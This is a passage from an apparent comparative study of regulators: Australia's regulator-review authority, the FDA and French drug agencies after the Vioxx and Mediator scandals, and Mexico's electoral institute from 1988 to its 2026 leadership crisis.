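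Hayne's most original proposal was a permanent independent body to judge how well APRA and ASIC did their jobs, so that the country would not have to wait for another scandal and royal commission to find out. Parliament created this body, the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority, in 2021. It has three part-time members and borrows its staff from the Treasury. The law requires it to carry out regular reviews, whereas the second review of Silicon Valley Bank happened because one official wanted it.

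The authority reported on ASIC in 2022 and on APRA in 2023. It found both generally effective and made recommendations on matters such as data and technology. In 2024 a Senate committee concluded that ASIC had comprehensively failed and that the government should break it up. The two inquiries addressed different questions, and the committee's chairman was an opposition politician and long-standing critic of ASIC. Still, the difference in their findings raises the suspicion that a small authority with borrowed staff will look at a regulator's systems and miss its failures. In 2023 the government moved to have the authority report every five years instead of every two, which would put the next assessment of ASIC in 2027 and of APRA in 2028.

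## Drug regulators in the United States and France after safety scandals

The FSA and the Federal Reserve had warnings in their files and did not act on them in time. For drug regulators, acting on a warning is awkward because it often means admitting that they approved a medicine that harms people. Careful review before approval can't prevent this, because trials usually involve a few thousand selected patients, and a rare or slow-developing harm may appear only once millions have taken the drug.

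The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its French counterpart, AFSSAPS, each left a dangerous drug on sale after serious warnings. Congress kept the FDA and gave it new powers, while the French parliament replaced AFSSAPS.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by the American company Merck, in May 1999. In a large Merck trial reported in November 2000, patients on a high dose of Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that Vioxx looked bad by comparison because naproxen protected the heart, but an outside study in 2002 found no such protection. That spring, about 18 months after the trial results were published, the FDA added the heart risk to the drug's label, but not in the "Warnings" section.

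*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004) is the fullest account from inside the agency. Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, told a Senate committee that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. He had spent nearly three years studying the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group. The risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high on the high dose, and 1.5 times as high on the low dose, as on a rival drug, Celebrex. When Graham concluded in August 2004 that nobody should take the high dose, managers pressed him to change his conclusions before presenting them. The head of the office that approves new drugs wrote that the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. The agency also approved Vioxx for children with arthritis that August.

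On 30 September 2004 Merck itself withdrew the drug, after another of its trials confirmed the risk. Graham's study implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. The risks seen in Merck's trials implied 88,000 to 139,000, of which he thought 30 to 40 percent were fatal. The higher range is rough because it assumes that ordinary patients faced the same added risk as trial patients, but even the lower figure would be a very large failure.

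Graham blamed the agency's structure. The office that had approved a drug also decided what to do if it later proved harmful, and the safety office could only try to persuade it. He also blamed the standard of proof. The FDA asks for strong statistical evidence that a drug works, which protects patients. It then asked for equally strong evidence that a drug on sale was harmful, which protects the drug. (Graham's claim that this meant waiting for 95 percent certainty simplifies what a significance test measures, but the burden did fall on whoever suspected harm.)

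Graham was involved in the dispute, and some of his managers were hostile to him. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* relays a Washington Post report that FDA managers had anonymously called a whistleblower charity to discredit him. But an outside inquiry confirmed his main structural complaint. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), a review the FDA had requested, found that the safety office had no formal role in drug regulation and no authority to act on drugs already on sale. It also found that the FDA lacked clear legal power over companies once a drug was approved and had to negotiate with them. A company could keep selling a drug while it disputed the wording of a proposed warning.

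Officials who had judged Vioxx safe had their own reasons to resist evidence that it wasn't, so capture by Merck isn't needed to explain their resistance. There was better evidence of industry influence among the FDA's outside advisers. In February 2005 a panel of 32 advisers narrowly voted that Vioxx could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back. The New York Times reported that ten of the panel's members had ties to the makers of such drugs, and that without them the vote would have been 14 to 8 against Vioxx's return.

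### The 2007 law

Graham had told senators to expect nothing useful from the Institute of Medicine. He was wrong about that, at least as far as legislation went. In September 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which adopted much of what the review had recommended on legal powers:

- Required studies. Before the act, the FDA could demand a study after approval only in a few situations, such as drugs approved early on limited evidence. It could now require one to investigate any serious safety risk, and fine a company that failed to carry it out.
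- Risk plans. The FDA could make a company run a programme to control a drug's dangers, for example by training prescribers or restricting who could dispense it.
- Label changes. A company now had 30 days to accept a new safety warning or object, and after a short discussion the FDA could order the change.
- Sentinel. The act told the FDA to build a system for searching health records for signs of harm, covering 100 million people by 2012. Until then the agency had relied mainly on doctors, patients and companies to report suspected side effects.

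Congress left out some of the recommendations that would have changed who held power inside the agency. The Institute of Medicine wanted the FDA's commissioner to serve a six-year term with protection from removal, because rapid turnover at the top had weakened the agency. Lester Crawford, for example, had resigned in September 2005, two months after the Senate confirmed him. The Institute also wanted the safety office to share authority with the drug-approval office over drugs already on sale. In its reply, which had the same title as the Institute's report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, the FDA instead promised organisational changes to improve communication between the two offices. It did not settle which would prevail when they disagreed.

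### Whether the new powers worked

The required studies have a mixed record of staying on schedule. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counted 1,636 open required studies in September 2024, of which 30 percent were behind their original schedule. About a quarter of those required under the 2007 safety power were behind, compared with about 40 percent of studies in children, which Congress had required under an earlier law.

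Figures for open studies can mislead because they leave out studies that have finished, so it is better to follow all the studies required in a single year. Of the 316 that the FDA required in fiscal 2018, companies had completed 35 percent to its satisfaction six years later, and 24 percent were late. The agency had released companies from another 20 percent, usually because a study had become impractical or pointless. Companies did somewhat better on the fiscal 2017 requirements, fulfilling 51 percent by 2023, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. That figure can include studies finished late, so the share finished on schedule is presumably lower.

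Some of the delay was the FDA's own, because it lacked the time to review all the evidence it had the legal power to demand. The 2007 act also required the agency to review a backlog of about 1,550 older drug studies that companies owed it. At the first count, companies had already submitted final reports for 565 of these, more than a third, and were waiting for the FDA to assess them. By the end of 2024 the agency had closed 98 percent of the backlog, about a quarter of that by releasing the company from its obligation, according to the FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found similar delays in newer work. More than half of the FDA's reviews of companies' submissions on some 1,400 follow-up studies between 2008 and 2013 were delayed or overdue, RAPS reported.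 The auditors also found 144 likely safety issues that FDA staff had not formally tracked.

One direct test of the law is whether the FDA now acts sooner when an approved drug proves harmful. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (February 2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues followed 560 new medicines approved between 2001 and 2019 and recorded the first safety withdrawal, new or stronger boxed warning (the FDA's most severe kind) or public safety notice. The FDA took such action within five years on 20.7 percent of the drugs approved before the law took effect and 14.4 percent of those approved after. After adjusting for differences between the drugs, the researchers found no statistically significant change in the time to first action. But among drugs on which the FDA acted within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

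This is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem. The adjusted estimate suggested a large speedup, but its margin of error was wide enough to include no change. The fall from 3.1 to 1.8 years is encouraging, but it leaves out every drug on which the agency acted late or never. Fewer safety actions could mean safer drugs or a less watchful regulator. The study doesn't show whether the law worked, but it does rule out the claim that the law clearly worked.

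Sentinel gave the FDA a tool it lacked in 2000. After many reports of bleeding in patients on a new blood thinner, dabigatran, the agency used Sentinel's pilot system to check how common serious bleeding was. The rate was no higher than with the older drug warfarin, and dabigatran stayed on sale. Judith Maro and co-authors reported in 2023 that the FDA had used the full system to examine 133 safety concerns between 2016 and 2021, and had reached a regulatory decision on 54. In 197 other instances, staff judged Sentinel insufficient. Insurance claims record blood clots and heart attacks fairly well, but are a poor way to link a drug to birth defects or cancer. Sentinel is therefore better suited to investigating another case like Vioxx than many other kinds of harm.

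Risk plans have the weakest record. The FDA had approved 284 by September 2019, according to *Adaptation for Regulatory Application*. In 2013 the health department's inspector general examined 49 and found that the FDA judged only seven to have met all their goals. Nearly half of the companies' assessments lacked information the agency had requested. One plan covered fast-acting fentanyl products, which can kill people who have not built up a tolerance to opioids. In 2019 a team at Johns Hopkins University used FDA documents to show that 35 to 55 percent of patients prescribed these products lacked the required tolerance. The agency had known of the problem for years and made few substantial changes.

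### User fees and the charge of capture

The FDA's funding has also drawn criticism. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees for product reviews, and in return the agency accepts deadlines, normally ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. For most new drugs, that period starts after a two-month filing period. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. By the time of the Institute of Medicine review, fees supplied over half the drug centre's money, and the review found that the goals attached to them favoured speed too heavily over safety. The Institute preferred taxpayer funding for the new safety work. Congress provided some public money but also raised the fees.

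The Office of Thrift Supervision lived on fees from lenders that could choose another regulator, which gave it a reason to go easy on them. But a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States can't go to a rival of the FDA, and it pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The agency therefore doesn't lose a customer when it rejects one. It does turn down some applications, at least at first. Of those filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA says it approved 76 percent of the priority applications and 68 percent of the standard ones in the first round of review.

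The fees also let industry shape the goals by which the FDA measures its performance, without influencing any single decision. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates these goals with the companies. If the programme lapsed, the agency would lose a large part of its staff budget.

The evidence on harm is mixed. In 2002 congressional auditors found that 3.1 percent of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the FDA began collecting fees from drug companies were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after. The difference is small and based on few withdrawals. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed some of the data, but a 2012 study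 by Carpenter's group found a similar pattern. If the finding is right, the harm came from rushing to meet deadlines, and a taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines would face the same temptation.

The charge of capture therefore fails Carpenter and Moss's strict test. Patients with AIDS and cancer campaigned for faster review, as did industry. The narrower claim that the fees drew money and attention away from drugs already on sale is plausible, and Congress could address that problem by changing the goals.

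### Mediator

France had a stronger case of capture. From 1976, the French company Servier sold benfluorex, under the brand name Mediator, for use alongside a diet by people with diabetes or high blood fats. The body converts benfluorex into norfenfluramine, the same active substance that it makes from fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant that Servier also sold. Fenfluramine can damage heart valves and cause a rare, often fatal disease of the arteries in the lungs. France restricted fenfluramine in 1995 and suspended it in 1997. By then, Mediator's chemistry should have alarmed any regulator, but the drug stayed on sale until November 2009.

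After Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, publicised the harm caused by Mediator, the government asked its social affairs inspectorate to investigate. Bensadon, Marie and Morelle (2011) took six weeks, conducted about a hundred interviews and published nearly 200 supporting documents with their report, *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR*. They found that Servier had played down the drug's appetite-suppressing effect from the beginning, and had even tried to change its generic name because the ending "-orex" marks appetite suppressants.

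The state's decisions were inconsistent. In 1995 the health ministry banned pharmacists from mixing preparations that contained benfluorex because it was an appetite suppressant, but the drug agency let Servier keep selling it because the agency's evaluators did not consider it one. In April 1997 the agency removed diabetes from the drug's approved uses, as its own experts had advised. Seven weeks later it reversed that decision, and the inspectors concluded that only a senior official in the evaluation directorate could have ordered the letter informing Servier of the reversal.

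Doctors reported a case of heart valve disease in February 1999 and a case of the lung disease that June. The inspectors thought the agency should have withdrawn Mediator that year. A technical committee discussed the drug at 17 meetings between 1995 and 2005, but in that period the national safety commission's agenda never included withdrawing it on the potential-danger grounds. The agency kept waiting for new studies that Servier offered. In 2006 state auditors criticised the agency's delay over several drugs, including Mediator. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the agency's director wrongly replied that Mediator was no longer on sale.

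The experts who advised the agency often also worked for industry, and some did not declare it. At least two of the agency's most important officials formed financial ties with Servier after leaving. A representative of the drug industry's trade association sat on the agency's committees. Bensadon and colleagues concluded that the agency had a structural conflict of interest. They attributed it to this close cooperation with industry, not to the industry charges that funded the agency. This agrees with the American evidence on user fees, although the inspectors did not test the claim.

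Bensadon, Marie and Morelle (2011) put the deaths at between 500 and 2,000 in a second report that June, *Rapport sur la pharmacovigilance et gouvernance de la chaîne du médicament*, and stated outright that companies had captured the regulator. The claim is stronger than most by Carpenter and Moss's test. The public interest was clear, since the drug did little good and could kill. The agency had departed from its own decisions in Servier's favour, and Servier had worked for decades to bring that about. The evidence that Servier's pressure caused the agency's failure is weaker, because the inspectors also described an overloaded, legalistic agency that feared lawsuits and looked for scientific consensus before it acted. Such an agency might have been slow to act without any pressure.

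### From AFSSAPS to ANSM

The second report proposed to rebuild AFSSAPS rather than abolish it. The agency's monitoring of drug safety was weak. One person ran the national database of side effects until January 2011, and in 2010 staff did not assess 82.5 percent of the safety updates on nationally approved drugs. The inspectors wanted about twenty senior in-house experts free of industry ties, separate directorates for approving and monitoring drugs, and access to health insurance records covering 63 million people.

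In January 2011 the French health minister, Xavier Bertrand, told the National Assembly that the government could not keep the drug regulator, AFSSAPS, as it was. A law of December 2011 replaced it with the National Agency for the Safety of Medicines and Health Products (ANSM), which opened in May 2012. According to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, AFSSAPS itself descended from an agency that the state created in 1993 after an earlier scandal, over contaminated blood.

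The law also required agency staff in sensitive posts and outside experts to publicly declare their interests from the previous five years. Companies had to disclose their agreements with doctors, patient groups and others in the health field, along with gifts and other benefits worth €10 or more, in a public database that opened in 2014. Industry lost its seats on the agency's governing board. The agency gained the power to order studies after approval. The state took over the agency's funding, so industry charges no longer went to it directly.

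Disclosure rules need someone to check the declarations. In 2016 France's national audit office examined conflicts of interest in the country's health agencies and found incomplete declarations, weak checks and a public database that was hard to use. The rules had made it easier for journalists and rivals to find conflicts, but an expert who left something out still had a fair chance of not being caught.

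There is also a problem of timing for anyone who credits the new agency with the change. AFSSAPS grew bolder before its replacement. In February 2011 it suspended buflomedil, a circulation drug, without waiting for a European review, and that June it suspended the diabetes drug pioglitazone after a study of insurance records. Bensadon and colleagues read this as the start of a change in culture. It came after the scandal and alongside a change of director, but before any new statute. (The agency was not uniformly bold: it left trimetazidine, another drug its advisers wanted to suspend, to a European procedure.)

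The best evidence of improved results dates from 2018. That year ANSM and the national health insurer set up a joint unit to study drug safety in insurance records. The unit found that women who took high doses of the hormone drug cyproterone for more than six months had about seven times the usual risk of meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining, and ANSM restricted the drug's use. AFSSAPS had missed this type of harm with Mediator and had failed to use this type of data. But the new system was still slow, since French surgeons had raised the alarm about cyproterone a decade earlier.

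### The courts, valproate and Levothyrox

In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter, and fined it €2.7 million. A former senior executive received a four-year suspended sentence. The court also fined ANSM €303,000 for manslaughter and injury through negligence, because the agency had inherited AFSSAPS's legal liability. ANSM did not appeal. In December 2023 an appeal court added a fraud conviction, raised Servier's fines to more than €9 million and ordered it to repay about €415 million to health insurers.

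By then ANSM faced trouble over other drugs, including valproate, an epilepsy medicine sold in France mainly by Sanofi. Valproate can cause malformations and developmental disorders in children whose mothers take it during pregnancy. Doctors had known about the malformations since the 1980s, but more than 14,000 pregnant women in France took the drug between 2007 and 2014. In 2016 the social affairs inspectorate faulted both the company and the authorities for reacting slowly. The health authorities later estimated that valproate had caused major malformations in 2,150 to 4,100 children since 1967. In 2020 judges placed ANSM under formal investigation for negligence. AFSSAPS was responsible for much of the delay, but strong restrictions came only after a European review in 2014, two years after ANSM took over.

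Levothyrox was a different sort of failure. About three million people in France took this thyroid medicine, made by the German company Merck, which is now separate from the American Merck that made Vioxx. ANSM had asked for a more stable formula, and in March 2017 the company changed the inactive ingredients. Tens of thousands of patients reported fatigue, hair loss and other symptoms. Many had not known about the change. In 2019 the agency published a study of more than two million patients that found no increase in serious illness. By then, hundreds of thousands of people had signed a petition for the old formula, and the government had imported supplies of it. In 2022 judges placed the agency under formal investigation for deception.

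An investigation does not prove wrongdoing, and ANSM may well have been right about the drug, but it could not get people to believe it. Bratspies argues that people judge the institution when they can't judge the decision, which closely fits this case. A patient with new symptoms had no way to evaluate a study of two million people, but knew about Mediator. Surveys on vaccines are consistent with this, though they do not measure trust in ANSM itself. In a 67-country survey published in 2016, 41 percent of French respondents doubted that vaccines were safe, more than in any other country. In a separate survey in 2018 the figure was about a third, still the highest in the world.

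### Reform compared with replacement

France replaced its drug regulator while the United States kept its own, but the difference was smaller than it sounds. ANSM, the new French agency, took over most of its predecessor's staff, work and legal liabilities, so France largely reformed an existing organisation under a new name. Both countries gave their regulators power to demand studies after approval, and both began using insurance records to detect side effects instead of waiting for doctors to report them. These shared changes produced some of the clearest gains in both countries, which suggests that keeping or replacing the agency mattered less than the data it could use and the studies it could order afterwards.

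France did more than the United States to address conflicts of interest. This fit its view of what had gone wrong, because Mediator involved closer ties between the regulator and one company than anyone has shown for Vioxx. Replacing the agency does not appear to have won much public trust. It implied that the old agency was beyond repair, yet many of the same people stayed on and had to explain the next scandal. The comparison can't show how replacing the agency affected trust, because Mediator was on sale for 33 years and Vioxx for five, and the French had other reasons to distrust health officials.

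### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

Job cuts and leadership turnover are now testing whether the FDA's recovery will last. In April 2025 the health department cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs, nearly a fifth. It said that it had spared drug reviewers and inspectors, but many of their support staff lost their jobs. Leadership also turned over faster than in the years that had worried the Institute of Medicine. At least five people ran the drug centre during 2025. One of them, the veteran cancer reviewer Richard Pazdur, retired about three weeks after his appointment.

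The agency's handling of a gene therapy that summer showed how exposed a decision on an approved product could be to outside pressure. In July 2025, the FDA asked the company Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, its gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, after patients treated with Sarepta's gene therapies had died of liver failure. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later. Within another week, the agency let shipments resume for patients who could still walk. Vinay Prasad, the official responsible, left the next day after attacks from conservative commentators and patients' families, and returned in under two weeks. In November, the FDA added a boxed warning and limited the treatment to patients who could walk. The result was defensible, but the way the agency reached it gave companies and patients little idea who was deciding.

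Other decisions raised similar doubts. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers promising a decision within one to two months to companies whose products served national priorities. That standard is loose enough to let political appointees choose favourites. In February 2026 the agency refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, then reversed itself about a week later. But the FDA also published more than 200 of its past letters rejecting drug applications, which companies had usually kept private or described selectively.

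Public confidence in the FDA had fallen before most of this happened. In surveys by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of Americans who trusted the agency at least a fair amount to make the right health recommendations fell from 65 percent in June 2023 to 53 percent in January 2025. These surveys start too late to show whether trust recovered after Vioxx, and the pandemic had divided opinion on health agencies along party lines.

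The six-year term for the FDA commissioner that Congress declined to enact might have steadied the agency, but it would have been vulnerable to legal challenge. The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had almost the same protection until the Supreme Court struck it down. The powers Congress gave the FDA in 2007 have lasted because they are written into drug law and no president has tried to repeal them. Using them still depends on experienced staff and on officials who can order a company to act without fearing for their jobs.

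## Mexico's election authority after the disputed votes of 1988 and 2006

In 1988 Mexico had no independent election authority. The interior ministry ran elections, and the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had won every race for president, senator and state governor since 1929. Within twelve years Mexico had built an authority that oversaw the PRI's defeat and that both winners and losers trusted. It then lost the confidence of much of the country over a close result in 2006, and politicians have fought over the authority ever since.

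### The count of 1988

In the presidential election of 6 July 1988, the PRI's candidate, Carlos Salinas, faced Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, who had led dissidents out of the party the year before. With only 2 percent of the tally sheets counted, the PRI was losing in and around Mexico City and the race was very close when the interior ministry's screens went blank. Officials blamed overloaded telephone lines, but President Miguel de la Madrid later wrote in his memoirs that he had told them to stop the public count. Four days after the vote, officials declared Salinas the winner with 50.4 percent, against 31.1 percent for Cárdenas.

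Much of the tampering seems to have happened in the 300 district councils that added up results from the polling stations, although the blank screens became the symbol of the fraud. The PRI had a guaranteed majority on every council. According to an opposition account, the secretary of one district council in Puebla added a zero to Salinas's totals, turning 73 votes into 730. Decades later, image-recognition software found blatant alterations in about a third of more than 50,000 tally sheets. They were more common where no opposition representative had watched the polling station. Nobody can say whether Cárdenas won, because officials published only district totals and the government destroyed the ballots in 1992.

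### The reforms of 1990 to 1996

The PRI gave up control of elections in stages, usually under pressure. Congress made three main changes:

- In 1990 it created the Federal Electoral Institute (IFE), with the interior minister in the chair. The institute built a new voter roll and issued a new voting card, and the parties could post representatives at polling stations.
- In 1994 "citizen councillors" with no party post replaced the magistrates on the institute's council, and the parties' own representatives lost their votes there.
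- In 1996 the interior minister left the council. A president and eight councillors, none of them party members, now ran the institute for seven-year terms.

Aparicio and Ley (2008), in *Electoral Institutions and Democratic Consolidation in the Mexican States, 1990-2004*, note that earlier research had linked almost every major reform to stronger electoral competition or to a new president with weak support. The exception was in 1994, when an armed uprising in the southern state of Chiapas made all the parties keen to show that elections worked better than armed revolt. They compared 31 states and found that election bodies gained more legal independence where races for governor and the state legislature became closer, but that closer municipal races had no such effect. This fits Stigler's view that a body changes when its political support changes.

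PRI leaders also seem to have expected to keep winning, and to benefit from winning cleanly. They were wrong about the first part.

### How the institute worked

The council's members needed a two-thirds vote in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, and no party had that many seats, so the parties bargained. Each could propose councillors roughly in proportion to its seats, none could name a majority, and any party to the deal could veto another's nominee. In 1996 all four parties in the chamber took part. The PRI sponsored three members, including the council's president, José Woldenberg. The conservative National Action Party (PAN) sponsored two. The left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD), which Cárdenas had helped to found, sponsored three and shared a fourth with a small ally.

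A professional career service under the council ran the institute's local offices. Its members entered by competitive examination and were regularly evaluated, so a new council could not simply appoint its allies. Such a service also protects existing staff, who at first included officials from the years of PRI control. In the late 1990s councillors argued over how easily they could replace these officials.

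Other safeguards covered the vote itself. The parties could inspect the voter roll, which made it harder to add dead or invented voters. Citizens drawn by lot staffed the polling stations and counted the ballots there, with party representatives watching. Rigging the count would have required corrupting these citizens at many thousands of polling stations at once.

A separate election court heard appeals against the council's decisions. Parties and others challenged one decision in nine between 1996 and 2000, and one in five between 2003 and 2005. The share that the court overruled doubled, from about 4 to 8 percent.

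The councillors belonged to no party, but they were not neutral. *Partisanship in non-partisan electoral agencies and democratic compliance* (Estévez, Magar and Rosas, 2008) examined 1,699 council votes between 1996 and 2006, of which 728 were not unanimous. The study used the patterns in those 728 votes to place each councillor on a scale, and 18 of the 20 stood roughly where their sponsoring party would suggest. It concludes that the institute earned trust because each main party had a watchdog on the council who could check the others.

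The voting record supports the claim that councillors leaned toward their sponsors. It can't show that this balance produced the trust, because the career service, the new voter roll and the court were introduced in the same few years. A later test by the same researchers, Magar, Rosas and Estévez (2022), found evidence that mostly fitted their account.

### The results of 1997 and 2000

In 1997 the PRI lost its majority in the Chamber of Deputies, and in 2000 it lost the presidency to Vicente Fox of the PAN. The losers accepted both results. In 2003 the PAN, now in government, came second in the congressional elections and accepted that result too.

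The institute's fines are stronger evidence of its conduct than its honest vote count, which was not much of a test because the government was ready to concede. In 2003 it fined the PRI 1 billion pesos, then about $90 million, over campaign money that came from the state oil company through its union. The same year it fined Fox's own alliance about half as much over hidden donations. Few of the bank or drug regulators in the earlier cases acted as boldly against those with power over them.

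### The council of 2003 and the election of 2006

The council's term ended that autumn, and the parties it had just fined helped to choose its successor. The PRD demanded the council's presidency, and the other large parties refused. It broke off the talks at the last minute, and they went ahead without it. The PRI and the PAN sponsored four members each and the small Green party one. The PRD immediately accused the new council of lacking independence. (It had some responsibility for its own exclusion, because it had asked for more than the others would give.)

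On 2 July 2006 the PRD's candidate, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, lost the presidency to Felipe Calderón of the PAN by about 244,000 votes out of nearly 42 million, or 0.58 percentage points. López Obrador rejected the result and demanded a full recount, and his supporters camped for weeks on Mexico City's main avenue. The election court ordered a recount at about 9 percent of polling stations. The margin shrank by only about 10,000 votes, and in September the court confirmed Calderón's victory.

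Two surveys of 2,000 people, which IFE (2006) commissioned from the polling firm Parametría, show what happened to public trust:

| | May–June 2006 | September 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Good opinion of the institute | 65% | 51% |
| Bad opinion of the institute | 6% | 20% |
| Believed it independent of the federal government | 66% | 54% |
| Average score for performance, out of 10 | 8.11 | 7.15 |

Half the country still thought well of the institute, a better rating than many public bodies get. But an election authority particularly needs the trust of the losing side, and much of that side did not trust it. In a June 2007 poll by the newspaper Reforma, reposted by Banderas News, 36 percent of respondents still called the election fraudulent.

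### Did the exclusion cause the loss of trust?

Estévez and colleagues think the PRD's absence from the council mattered a great deal. In their model, a party accepts a ruling that hurts it because it knows somebody on the council is guarding its interests. The timing fits this model, since the PRD was attacking the council well before it had lost anything.

Other evidence fits less well. In May 2005, a year and a half after the exclusion, nearly two-thirds of Mexicans trusted the institute, more than trusted any other political institution. Its performance score rose slightly between September 2005 and just before the 2006 vote. The 2003 council also voted less in party blocs than its predecessors had, which counts against the claim that it was unusually partisan.

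Candidates sometimes rejected results even when their party had helped choose the council. The PRD sponsored three of the six citizen councillors in 1994, and Cárdenas still rejected that year's presidential result, although the interior minister chaired the council at the time. In 2012 López Obrador lost again, this time by more than six points and under a council that included members the PRD had backed. He rejected that result too, alleging that the PRI had bought votes.

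López Obrador had other grounds for suspicion in 2006. The year before, Fox's government had tried to strip him of his immunity from prosecution, which could have kept him off the ballot. After leaving office, Fox said he had lost that fight but got his revenge when his candidate won.

Surveys of the same voters before and after the election help to separate old distrust from new. About a quarter of PRD voters said both times that Mexico was not a democracy. Another quarter said so only after their candidate lost, compared with a tenth of PRI voters, whose candidate also lost. Estévez and colleagues attribute much of this difference to what party leaders told their supporters. The question was about democracy in general, so it measures trust in the institute only indirectly.

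The PRD's exclusion probably did not destroy trust by itself, but it gave the party's leaders a ready explanation for a defeat they had other reasons to resent. It also left the council without a member whom PRD voters might have believed. The party could still follow the council's work through the non-voting representative that every registered party had, but it did not share responsibility for the outcome. The exclusion might have mattered little if the margin had been several points. Mexico never held a vote as close as 2006 without the exclusion, so there is no direct comparison.

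### Replacing the council and then the institute

In 2007 Congress changed the constitution so that it could replace the councillors in stages, starting well before their terms ended in 2010. The council's president, Luis Carlos Ugalde, left that December. The reform also barred parties from buying radio and television advertising, which addressed one of the PRD's complaints about the 2006 campaign.

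Councillors were formally hard to dismiss. A majority of the Chamber of Deputies had to bring charges, and two-thirds of the Senate had to convict. Parties threatened impeachment 41 times in about a decade, by Estévez and colleagues' count, but never carried it out. These rules protected councillors from a single angry party, but not from the large parties agreeing to change the election law. Three of the four sets of non-party councillors chosen since 1990 lost some or all of their members early because Congress rewrote that law.

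Replacing the council brought the PRD back into the agreement. It also showed future councillors that they could lose their jobs over a result that the court had upheld. Trust did not clearly recover. Ortega Ortiz and Somuano Ventura, in *Estudio sobre la confianza en el Instituto Federal Electoral*, report that it moved between 47 and 63 percent in the following years. Losing parties and candidates challenged results from 20,000 polling stations in 2006 and 82,000 in 2012, even as the institute's technical work improved. Of the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2012, only the 2000 election produced a result that every contender accepted.

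In 2014 Congress replaced IFE with the National Electoral Institute (INE), which has a president and ten councillors serving nine-year terms. INE also appoints the members of state election authorities, several of which had been accused of serving a particular party. Becerra Chávez, in *Del Instituto Federal Electoral al Instituto Nacional Electoral*, describes the change as the exhaustion of party quotas. A technical committee now screens applicants and draws up shortlists, and the Chamber of Deputies chooses from them by a two-thirds vote. If the deputies can't agree, they draw lots among the finalists.

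In 2018 López Obrador, now leading a new party called Morena, won the presidency by about 30 points in an election run by the institute he had attacked for twelve years. His rivals conceded that night.

### Cuts and attempted reforms from 2022

López Obrador remained in conflict with the institute after he won the presidency. Prud'homme (2025) traces the stages of this conflict and the administrative, legal, legislative and political resources that those involved used. The budget for 2022 gave the institute nearly 5 billion pesos less than it had requested. In April 2022 López Obrador proposed a constitutional amendment under which voters would elect the councillors, but in December it fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the Chamber of Deputies.

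Morena then turned to ordinary legislation, which needed only a simple majority. The institute estimated that the package, known as Plan B, would have removed more than 80 percent of the posts in its career service. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against it, and in 2023 the Supreme Court struck it down because Congress had rushed it through without proper debate.

The career service indirectly protected the institute. A hostile government could not remove thousands of permanent officials just by replacing its head, as happened quickly at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It had to pass a law, which opponents could challenge in court. That defence now looks weaker, because elected judges took over the Supreme Court in 2025 and a 2024 amendment stopped courts from reviewing changes to the constitution.

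Appointments offered an easier route. When four seats, including the presidency, fell vacant in 2023, the deputies could not agree and drew lots. Guadalupe Taddei, an experienced election official from the state of Sonora, became president. López Obrador welcomed the choice, but Mexico News Daily reported doubts about how close the finalists were to Morena, and drawing lots could not remove any bias in the list of names. In 2024 Congress also moved powers from the council to its president, which weakened the other councillors as a check.

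### The institute in late 2026

The two-thirds rule forced parties to bargain only while no bloc had two-thirds of the seats. In 2024 Morena and its allies won more than half of the vote but less than two-thirds. The constitution allows a party's share of seats to exceed its share of votes by at most eight percentage points. ConstitutionNet's *Bargaining Among Partners* explains how the allies distributed their winning candidates so that each party stayed within the limit, while the bloc's combined excess was more than twice the limit. The electoral authorities accepted this on the ground that the limit applies to each party separately. Whether or not that reading was correct, the institute had approved a seat allocation that let one bloc choose the institute's own members.

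In April 2026 that bloc used its votes to elect three councillors to terms running to 2035, and the vote among deputies was 334 to 127 (The Rio Times, 2026).

President Claudia Sheinbaum, López Obrador's successor, has had less success in changing the institute itself. Her February 2026 reform would have cut party funding and limited the institute to operating during election periods (Morales 2026, *Sheinbaum presenta su propuesta de reforma electoral en México*). An institute that closed between elections would struggle to keep a career service. Sheinbaum's smaller allies helped defeat both her attempts at electoral reform because they feared losing seats that depend on proportional representation. She plans to try again after the congressional elections of June 2027 (Olivares Alonso and Hernández 2026, *Sheinbaum Says She Will Present Her Electoral Reform Proposal Again*).

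Taddei resigned on 26 October 2026, after press reports about contracts and conflicts of interest. She called for evidence and due process before anyone drew conclusions, in a statement printed in full in Aristegui Noticias' *Guadalupe Taddei se va del INE; presentará su renuncia este lunes* (2026). The federal audit office was already investigating, according to Sociedad Noticias' *Guadalupe Taddei anuncia su renuncia a la presidencia del INE* (2026). Within two days, fifteen other officials had resigned. Blanca Cruz García, one of the councillors elected in April, became interim president.

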